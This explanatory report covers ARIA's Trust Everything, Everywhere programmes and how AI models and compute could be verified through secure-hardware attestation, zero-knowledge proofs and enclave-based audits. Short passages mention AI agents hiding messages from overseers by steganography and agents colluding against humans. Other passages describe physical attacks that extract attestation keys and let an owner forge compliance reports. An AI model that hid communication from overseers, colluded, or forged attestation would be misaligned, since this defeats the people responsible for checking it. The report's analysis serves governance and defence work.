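# ARIA's Trust Everything, Everywhere and the verification of AI systems and compute

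## What ARIA funds and how it relates to checking AI

Trust Everything, Everywhere is a research funding area at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative science and technology. It supports work on cryptography, secure hardware and mathematical proofs about software, which let two parties who have no reason to trust each other check each other's claims. People who want to govern advanced AI need much the same tools. A regulator may want to know how a company trained a model, or a government may want to know whether a rival's data centre is being used as its owner declared, and the party under inspection will not want to reveal its secrets. The area's central programme is about helping AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and strike deals for a user) deal safely with one another, and ARIA did not set up the area for AI governance.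 The overlap comes partly from the technology and partly from the interests of the people who work there.

An Act of Parliament created ARIA, which started in 2023 and was modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, as Lewin reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (2025). Its largest planning unit is the opportunity space, a broad field that the agency considers important, neglected and ready for new funding. Within a space, a programme spends tens of millions of pounds on one objective. A Programme Director runs it, usually for three years, and can redirect or stop projects along the way. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), this arrangement creates urgency. Opportunity seeds are much smaller grants, up to £500,000 at first, for risky work that suits the space but falls outside its programmes.

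ARIA funds ways to check AI companies, so it needs some independence from them. In September 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned after taking a post at the AI developer Anthropic. The responsible minister, McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee that Clifford would stay until 6 November but would be recused from decisions that could favour Anthropic. McDonald also said that ARIA should not agree any partnerships with the company in the meantime.

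### The founding document

ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) argues that encryption and digital signatures made it safe to trade online but cannot verify physical facts, such as whether a medicine printed from an online file is the right medicine or whether a remote laboratory really ran an experiment. ARIA calls the resulting burden "trust overhead", which makes interactions slower, more expensive and less certain, or prevents them altogether. The agency argues that a new trust infrastructure would open up a "cyber-physical" economy, in which software acts on the material world. It proposes designing this infrastructure with formal security reasoning, which means stating exactly what an attacker can do and proving that the system withstands it, even where the system relies on quantum physics or DNA. It also expects AI to write a custom security protocol for each interaction, so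 that people without expertise can use one.

The document mentions AI verification only briefly. A chart of present and future technologies includes "Verifiable LLM weights", presumably a way to show which large language model produced an answer, and private inference, where a model works on a user's data without exposing it to whoever runs the model. Secure hardware also appears, as do tamper-proof sensors, followed by a question mark. ARIA also mentions chips whose tiny manufacturing flaws act as a fingerprint, so that a buyer can tell a genuine one from a copy. The closest the document comes to one state inspecting another is a paper in its reading list, by Glaser and colleagues, on checking nuclear warheads with a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets an inspector confirm a warhead is real without learning its design.

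### A steelmaker and its customer

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), one of the first projects ARIA funded in the space, is a £2.4m collaboration between the University of Cambridge, the nonprofit SINE Foundation and two smaller partners. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, describes a steel company that claims to use a low-carbon process, an everyday example of most of the ideas that AI verification needs. The company is the prover, the party that makes a claim, and its customer is the verifier, the party that checks it. In AI verification, the claim is about an AI system or the chips it runs on.

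A sample of the steel may show how the company made it, but not how much carbon was emitted in producing the electricity and hydrogen. The company's accounts would show that, but the company wants to keep them private. So it starts with records that somebody else vouches for. It downloads its transactions from its bank and uses a tool called TLSNotary to show that they came from the bank's website. It ties each payment to a digital invoice that includes product and emissions data. Trusted sensors can sign their readings, and certification bodies can issue digital certificates. The company then combines all these signed facts in a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The customer learns that the company bought a lot of green hydrogen and renewable power and no coke, without seeing any of the invoices. The hydrogen supplier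 can prove its own claims in the same way, and the steelmaker can use that proof as part of its own.

The mathematics proves only that the conclusion follows from the records. The customer still has to trust the bank's certificate and the sensors, and as Kleppmann notes, the company must also prove that it is not reselling someone else's dirty steel. A second bank account that the company hid would leave a similar gap. AI verification has the same weakness, because even a flawless proof about the computations a developer declared does not cover undisclosed chips.

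The steelmaker could also load its accounts into a program that both sides have agreed on and run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running and in what state, which shows the customer that the agreed program gave the answer. Every attestation depends on the security of the chip's hardware root of trust, which consists of a secret key and fixed logic. If the steelmaker rents the machine from a cloud company, using a TEE to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering the work is called confidential computing. Using a TEE is much faster than using a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker and rely on nobody having extracted the key.

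CCTI has yet to show that any of this changes behaviour. In *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, it hypothesises that agents equipped with such proofs will reach agreements where people, or agents without cryptography, would not. An earlier paper by Kleppmann and his doctoral student Jessica Man is closer to AI governance than the steel example, because it concerns proofs by a data centre operator about the use of its own machines. They showed how an operator could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing. Their goal was honest carbon accounting, and they counted only emissions from electricity, not from making the hardware.

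### Scaling Trust

CCTI's grant comes from Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50m. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme's director is Alex Obadia, a co-founder of Flashbots, which works on the Ethereum blockchain. Obadia wrote the programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), with the cryptography researcher Nicola Greco. They argue that to represent someone well, an agent needs intelligence, alignment with that person's preferences, and the ability to coordinate with others who have different goals and may be hostile. Industry is busy with the first two, so the programme focuses on coordination, where Obadia and Greco believe they can make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

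This division of labour is reasonable. Cryptographers have always designed for dishonest parties, and a protocol that needs well-meaning agents would be of little use. But it limits what we can conclude about AI safety from the results. A perfect protocol between two agents shows that each kept to the terms, but not whether either agent's goals were good or whether the model behind it is dangerous.

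The thesis also compares secure hardware with what Obadia and Greco call programmable cryptography, which includes computing on encrypted data and proving that a computation was done correctly. Programmable cryptography gives strong guarantees but is still too slow for many purposes. Secure hardware does similar jobs at a practical speed today, with weaker guarantees. Obadia and Greco recommend hardware where little is at stake or where it is one defence among several. They recommend cryptography where much is at stake, provided that the computation is light or the parties can bear the overhead. Training a frontier AI model fits neither case, because the stakes may include national security and the computation is among the largest that anyone runs. Obadia and Greco were not writing about that problem, but AI verification has to solve it, either by reducing how much needs to be proved or by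 making the hardware more secure.

The thesis lists, under "AI advantage", dealings that are possible for agents but not for people, and some of these would help an inspector. An agent can let another read its code, bind itself to a future action, or prove that it has erased something from memory. Obadia and Greco give the example of a lender who sees a customer's financial history and then proves that it has been erased. A developer would want something similar from an auditor who had examined its model. The list also includes steganographic communication, in which agents hide messages so that an overseer does not notice them, and this would be a serious problem for an inspector.

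The programme has three tracks. The Arena is a series of competitions in which each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, and earns points for completing the task and following the rules. Hostile teams try only to make the agents break the rules. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives the Arena an initial prize pool of £8m. The tooling track pays for open-source software that turns a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiates with the other side, chooses or designs a protocol, and reports back with evidence. The fundamental research track covers formal definitions of AI security, the automatic design of protocols, and ways to anchor trust in physical objects. This last area includes trusted hardware and tamper-resistant sensors, and is the part of the programme closest to the hardware that AI governance would need. ARIA expects the technology to be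 at about level 3 to 5 on the usual nine-level technology readiness scale, and wants to bring it to level 7, roughly a working prototype in real conditions.

### The first projects

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* lists, as part of its discovery work, fourteen short exploratory projects that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026, before the main awards. Three of their leaders, including Kleppmann, now have full grants. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects in the tooling track, one of which is CCTI. A team under Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is building an agent that reasons about the security of protocols between several agents, and Samuele Marro's Dovetail automates the design of such protocols. The RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents' ability to reverse-engineer, audit and verify cryptographic protocols. On the physical side, the company Matta supplies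 data from autonomous manufacturing, and Amanda Prorok at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements. The seventh is Project HAMMER, led by Davide Crapis. The tooling also includes TEE sandboxes, enclosed environments in which an agent's code can run without the machine's owner having access to it. The sandboxes are the part of the cohort most similar to proposals for attesting what an AI data centre is running.

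The research track has started with two teams, both approaching AI from cryptography and complexity theory. One is investigating whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself, and the other works on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof alongside each answer. The call had sought a research centre of £2m to £3m for each of the three main strands, including the physical one, but neither team's description matches the work on trusted hardware. ARIA may still fund a team that does, since it makes new awards quarterly through a rolling call. That call was still open on 4 December 2026, when ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* overview showed no newer awards.

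### The risks ARIA names

Obadia and Greco list several dangers in their own programme. Making the physical world easier for machines to verify also makes it easier to watch, which they say could lead to new surveillance programmes. Agents that know cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans", either on their own initiative or for a malicious user. Early versions may leak information. Autonomous systems may spread before anyone can interpret their inner workings, and the benefits may go to those with the most computing power. Obadia and Greco also note that some safety researchers think very capable AI should advise but never act. They reply that agents are coming anyway and should have the right infrastructure, though they grant that the disagreement deserves more examination.

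ARIA's safeguards against misuse are limited. An oversight board will rule on changes to the challenges, and ARIA plans to ban uses that could lead to surveillance and to forbid biometric inferences in the Arena. But software from the other two tracks must carry permissive open-source licences except in unusual cases, so anyone may use it for anything, including hidden coordination between agents. Openness helps verification because rival parties can inspect a tool before they rely on it, but it also prevents ARIA from controlling who uses the tool.

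### Safeguarded AI and the seed grant on hardware

The second programme in the space, the £59m Safeguarded AI, is older than Scaling Trust and came from a different opportunity space, Mathematics for Safe AI. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, still placed it there in May 2026. That August, Obadia and Ammann (2026) issued *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, a second version of the space's founding document, whose abstract calls for institutional as well as technical building blocks. Nora Ammann had helped to run Safeguarded AI from the start.

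David "davidad" Dalrymple originally planned the programme around a "gatekeeper" AI that would build products with mathematical safety guarantees for settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. General-purpose models then improved faster than he had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18m part of the programme intended for them and turned to a general toolkit for formal verification, which it would test in cybersecurity. Formal verification means writing a computer-checked proof that software meets its specification in every case, not just the tested ones. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports eight projects sharing £22m, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding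 pages describe a continuing call under which teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate red team attacks what they build.

This matters for checking AI because an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. If the code inside a TEE has a flaw that leaks secrets, the chip will still sign the attestation. Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of such flaws, and in its revised programme thesis ARIA extends the goal to processor designs and cryptographic components. ARIA says the purpose of the work is to make software and infrastructure in general more secure.

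The programme's leadership has been less stable than its funding. Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in the spring of 2026 and became a technical adviser. ARIA now describes Ammann as the former Programme Director, and in late November its team list had nobody in the post. Ammann's interests are closer to AI verification than the programme's aims are. In *Nora Ammann*, a profile for the research training scheme MATS, she describes her work as laying foundations for independently verifiable claims about AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, "from secure silicon to software".

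Ammann's seed grants include "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", led by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* seeds page lists it as active, among projects on mathematical approaches to verifying, understanding and controlling AI. The title could refer to verifying chips or to verifying how models behave when they run on chips, so it is weak evidence that ARIA is funding hardware for AI governance.

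### Three uses in AI governance

An AI developer or data centre operator could use the steelmaker's tools to attest to what it is running. Its chips would sign statements about the software on them, and a customer or regulator would check the signatures. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a laboratory that continuously proves it complies with security requirements. ARIA's TEE sandboxes use the same technology, and its verified software could make the signatures more informative.

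A developer could also prove claims about a model while keeping the model secret, such as that it passed certain safety evaluations or that its training included particular safeguards. Zero-knowledge proofs are the obvious way to do this, and TEEs would take less computation. ARIA's closest project is the one on self-proving models, but proving that one answer is correct doesn't prove how a developer trained the model.

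Accounting for compute is the use furthest from what ARIA funds, and neither of ARIA's programmes aims to do it. Some rules for AI apply above a compute threshold, an amount of computation in a training run, so a verifier has to know how much work a prover's chips have done and whether any of it was an undeclared workload, one the operator did not report. ARIA's connection to this use is through Ammann, who co-wrote an essay for the Institute for Progress in August 2025 on building verification into AI hardware. Ammann and the co-authors state that they wrote it in a personal capacity.

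## How secure hardware attests what it runs, and how it fails

Attestation is the verification tool closest to practical use, because processors and AI chips already on sale can do it. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they mean the same file, without either showing the file to the other.

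### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The procedure begins at the factory, where the manufacturer fixes a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key, but making them requires the secret key. NVIDIA is the largest maker of AI chips, and its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the secret key in its chips never reaches any software or the machine around the chip.

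When the machine starts, fixed logic checks the firmware, the built-in software that runs before everything else. Each layer of software then checks the next before handing over control. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call this a chain of trust, and in NVIDIA's version the chip refuses any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. Along the way the machine records a hash of what it loads. A verifier anywhere in the world can then send a fresh random number and ask for a report:

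report = Sign(key, hash of firmware, hash of code, hash of input, random number)

The chip returns the hashes and the random number together with the signature. As long as the key is secret, the signature shows that the report came from a secure chip and not an ordinary computer. The firmware hash rules out altered firmware and old versions with known holes, the code hash rules out a substitute program, and the input hash rules out substitute data or a substitute model. The random number prevents the prover from saving a good report and sending it again later. Because one signature covers everything, the prover can't combine the firmware hash from one machine with the code hash from another.

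To check the report, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's key. It then compares the firmware hash with the manufacturer's list of approved values, and the other hashes with values the two sides have agreed on.

Suppose a developer has registered a model with a regulator by handing over the hash of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer says that this model, and not a newer untested one, is running on a certain server. The two sides agree on a program for running the model, and each builds it from the same source code to find its hash. The developer starts the server, and the program loads the weights. The chip can't identify a model, so the program must hash the weights and pass the result to the chip to put in its report. The regulator sends a random number and checks the report that comes back. If everything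 matches, the regulator has confirmed, without seeing the weights, that a genuine chip was running the agreed program and that the program had loaded the registered model.

The certificate identifies a chip but not its location, so the regulator also needs a record of which chip is in which server. The report also describes only one moment, and NVIDIA notes that attestation in commercial use typically happens once, at start-up. A regulator would have to request new reports at unpredictable times, or read the agreed program closely enough to be sure that it can't swap models later.

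Companies, however, mostly use the same exchange to protect a model from whoever owns the server. The model arrives encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, as NVIDIA describes in its design for confidential AI systems.

### From processors to AI accelerators

TEEs first appeared in central processors (CPUs), but large AI models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to protect data and code while in use, according to Red Hat (2026), a software company. A program that uses the GPU starts in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off section of an Intel or AMD processor that the server's owner cannot read. Driver software there sets up a shared secret key with the GPU's firmware and encrypts traffic between the two chips. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which must pass before computation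 on the GPU starts.

A verifier therefore needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU. Intel offers a service that collects each chip's evidence separately, checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's to a checking service run by NVIDIA, and returns a combined result. That result cannot be trusted if either set of evidence is false.

The protection slows a model only slightly, at least when it is answering users' requests. In NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 chips, turning it on cut output by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. Those figures don't cover training, where the chips exchange far more data with each other.

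The governance literature has fallen behind on whether the protection covers many GPUs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms published in April, says that current implementations "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads" and so suit only small verification tasks. Ansari took this from an earlier paper on hardware guarantees, and it was already out of date. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed a mode for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that places eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. A weakness of that mode is that NVIDIA left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

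The one-GPU limit still applied to the newer Blackwell generation that month, and NVIDIA called it temporary. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting the links between GPUs. A customer later confirmed running eight-GPU machines with those links fully encrypted, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA's current list of supported platforms includes multi-GPU use of the B200, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* add the B300. NVIDIA describes its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and says the platform's chips are in full production.

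Attestation can therefore cover a model that fits in one rack. Covering a whole frontier training run is harder, so Ansari's broader worry still applies in a weaker form. Frontier runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill nearly 1,400 such racks, and a verifier would need to combine their reports and also learn what data passed between the racks. In August 2025 the protected modes were also incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters commonly use to move data directly between network equipment and GPU memory.

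### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report does not show that the program or the model it serves is safe. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Somebody has to examine the program and the model separately, and the attestation then shows that what ran is what they examined.

Attestation, like zero-knowledge proofs, does not cover undisclosed machines. A developer could run an unregistered model on another server that never has to produce a report. Some machines cannot produce one at all. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support this kind of protection, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's.

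Everything else depends on the manufacturer's honesty. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) separates this assumption into several parts. The user has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip as it claims and built that design, and that nobody kept a copy of the secret key during manufacture. The user also has to trust that an attacker holding the chip can't extract the key cheaply, that computations don't leak secrets, and that nobody can forge a report some other way. A manufacturer that kept the keys could sign a report for any program, and no check by the verifier would reveal it.

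Outsiders can do little to test these assumptions. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to be pieced together from scattered public information. Only the software module that connects the GPU to the operating system is open source, and the paper offers reasoned guesses about some parts that experiments could not reach. The research also found security weaknesses, which were reported to NVIDIA. A bank renting cloud servers may accept that much secrecy, but a Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, all American companies, and I can't see why the inspector would.

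### When the suspect owns the chip

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the server. That company usually guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose, and it gains little by attacking its own customers. In AI governance, the owner of the chip may be the party whose claim the verifier doubts. It can give skilled engineers months of unobserved physical access to the server. If the owner is a government, it can also fund an expensive attack.

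In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that Battering RAM and WireTap broke TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. Both attacks worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, defeated TEEs in newer processors that use DDR5. The team used equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, and obtained the processors' attestation keys as well as private data.

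The attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although it did not target NVIDIA's chips directly. The GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine in the processor next to it, so with the processor's key the researchers could run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur promised protection against "basic physical attacks" but excluded "sophisticated" ones. An attack that needs under $1,000 of equipment is hard to call sophisticated, though TEE.fail went through Intel's and AMD's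 chips, not NVIDIA's.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) rejects the argument that physical attacks are out of scope, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". I think the makers have a reasonable case for cloud customers, since a locked building and a contract also provide some protection, but for governance Schneier is plainly right.

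A stolen key also does more harm in governance than in commerce. An attacker who breaks into a customer's TEE gets the secrets on that machine, but a developer who extracts the key from its own server can sign whatever report the regulator hopes to see. The hashes will match, the certificates will be genuine, and the fresh random number won't expose the forgery, because the developer can sign that too. A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a key it knows was stolen, but this developer has no reason to disclose that it has the key.

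One way round the problem is to have somebody else house the chips. Bellemare notes that some blockchain projects already accept TEEs only if a large cloud company houses them, which makes the cloud company a trusted party. AI developers increasingly have the same choice. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, under which a developer controls dedicated servers in another company's data centre, and NVIDIA says that the data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. A regulator could then rely on the owner to keep the developer away from the hardware. This might work for a national regulator if the two companies don't collude, but it would not work between rival states, since either could give orders to a cloud company on its own soil. It also leaves out developers that own their data centres.

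Ansari describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation fit for governance as substantial but narrowing, and proposes tamper evidence as a more modest standard. Nuclear inspectors need equipment that shows when somebody has opened it, not equipment that nobody can open. Tamper-evident AI hardware would have to be hard to attack without leaving a trace, and physical inspections or enclosures that react to tampering could help. Today's TEEs do not meet even this standard, because a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a real one.

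### Chips that need less trust

Bellemare works on blockchains, where users would like to trust neither the chip's owner nor its maker. The remedies in that research agenda would suit AI verification for the same reason. One is to stop storing the secret key, because an attacker with good imaging equipment could read a key stored in fuses. A physically unclonable function (PUF), the kind of circuit behind the chip fingerprints in ARIA's founding document, turns manufacturing irregularities into a number unique to its chip. The chip can regenerate its key from these irregularities each time it powers up. The manufacturer can't choose the irregularities or copy them to another chip, and researchers expect that probing most PUFs would destroy the key.

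Simple PUFs that generate a single key are in wide commercial use, especially in small connected devices. Heat and voltage changes disturb their output, so the chip has to correct errors before using it. PUFs that answer a huge number of different challenges have a poor security record, because attackers have trained machine-learning models to predict the answers. Bellemare wants more research into the security limits of even the simple kind.

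A PUF protects a key at rest but not in use, and TEE.fail recovered keys that the processor was using. Bellemare proposes to protect keys in use with masking, which splits a secret into random pieces so that measuring one of them reveals nothing. A PUF also doesn't stop a dishonest maker from adding a hidden circuit that reads out the finished key. Sanctum, an academic processor design that uses a PUF, assumes that the maker may try to read the key but will build the chip as designed.

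Removing that assumption requires a public design and a way to check that the physical chip matches it. OpenTitan is the best-known public design for a root of trust. For the check, Bellemare points to microscope imaging of finished chips and to an infrared technique by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. The most detailed imaging generally destroys the chip, so an inspector would examine a random sample. If a manufacturer had altered a fraction f of its chips, the chance that n randomly chosen chips would all look clean is (1 − f)^n. With 1% of the chips altered, an inspector would have to image about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, so the verifier would need to tie each key to a known server rather than accept any genuine key as evidence about any machine.

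The size of AI chips is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its design is secret. The design of a small, separate security chip would be much easier to publish and inspect, but that chip could attest only to the activity it could observe on the large one. None of this is close to deployment. Bellemare expects such a TEE to take a long time to develop, if it is possible at all, and Ansari classes TEEs fit for governance on AI accelerators as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

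The Trustless TEE initiative is trying to build chips of this kind, whose users would not have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots presented its work in a talk called "Hardness in silicon" at the workshop ARIA held in October 2025 to shape Scaling Trust. The initiative does not appear among ARIA's grants, and none of the discovery projects that ARIA funded after the workshop has a title about secure chips. ARIA could still fund this work under its open call.

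## Proving claims about a model without revealing it

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's online service reveals the test questions to the developer, and they could end up in the next model's training data. To keep the questions private, the auditor needs a copy of the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received frontier weights to protect a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Partly for such reasons, outsiders "lack reliable ways" to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

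### The warhead protocol

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead, the inspector wants to confirm that the object in the container is real. A radiograph would confirm this, but it would also reveal the design. An older approach puts a computer between the detector and the inspector and shows only a green or red light, but then the inspector has to trust the computer's result, and the state has to trust that the computer won't leak the design. The zero-knowledge protocol in ARIA's reading list never records the sensitive image.

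Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (early version, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident about the tenth pair. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of that pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, she would get away with it only if Bob left that pair uncounted, a chance of one in ten. Repeating the game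 reduces her chance.

With warheads, one "bag" is a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the other is the item under inspection. The buckets are neutron detectors that the host has secretly preloaded with counts. Neutrons pass through each item and add to the counts. Each detector keeps only three binary digits, so its count returns to 0 after 7, and a detector that starts at 5 and registers 4 more shows 1. Each image alone looks like random noise, but subtracting one from the other exposes any difference. In computer simulations, removing 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core produced a clear difference.

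In a later version, the inspector chooses at random which preloaded detectors go with which item. A host with a fake has to guess the choice in advance, so it passes each round half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The protocol shows only that two objects match, so someone must first establish that the reference object is a real warhead. Matching AI models is easy, since it only requires comparing hashes of their weights. It is harder to show how a secret model behaves or how its developer made it.

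### Audits inside a TEE

A TEE lets an auditor test a secret model with secret questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a protocol for this. The TEE first generates a fresh encryption key and attests to the key and its software. After checking the attestation, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only this TEE can open them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the test or the model can't interfere with the rest of the system, and releases one overall score. A signed statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model through a TEE can check that it is the same model that received that score.

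The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's TEEs, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it in. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, so the signed score was for a weaker model than the original. GPUs with TEEs have since removed most of the extra cost, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead near zero for a model with 70 billion parameters.

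The first trial between a developer and a government institute took place in 2024, using a small public model and a public dataset as stand-ins for private ones. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2 on five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

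In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using a single H100 in Google's cloud. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

Each side contributed code as well as data, and either side's code could have leaked the other's secrets. Neither wanted to show all of its code. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, and nothing runs until both sides approve. Software guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

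The trial fell short of this design. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. According to Trask and colleagues, a TEE protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test. The physical attacks of 2025 suggest that a machine's owner may not need the chip maker's help. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports the weaker claim that Google was unlikely to see them by accident and would have had to cheat to see them on purpose.

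The public learned that the method can work but learned nothing about Gemini's safety. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Trask and colleagues also describe no check that the tested weights are the ones Google serves to customers. The Cambridge design would provide that check. They found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, not computing. More institutions may soon gain experience with both, since NIST, the American standards agency, has agreed to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

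### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's work

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker but takes far more computation. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the developer's computer keeps the intermediate results and builds a proof that the answer came from running the model with the committed weights on that prompt. To check the proof, the verifier needs only the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

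Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it because random tests catch almost any error. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check a claim that AB = C, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a false C almost always fails. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) includes this test, and larger proof systems use more elaborate tests related to it.

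Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, and one processor core could check it in 19 seconds. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would reveal closed weights, so the system suits open models.

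Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved inference by Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. On one H100, it processes about 111 tokens a second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one token of output, and it does not show that the provider followed the rules for choosing among likely words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems.

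Model size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to using these proofs on frontier AI, although the largest models now exceed a trillion parameters. The short windows and the expense are bigger obstacles. A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times its present hardware. It could instead commit to all its answers and then prove a random one in a thousand, which at Song's ratio would add 7% to 9% to the cost of processing prompts.

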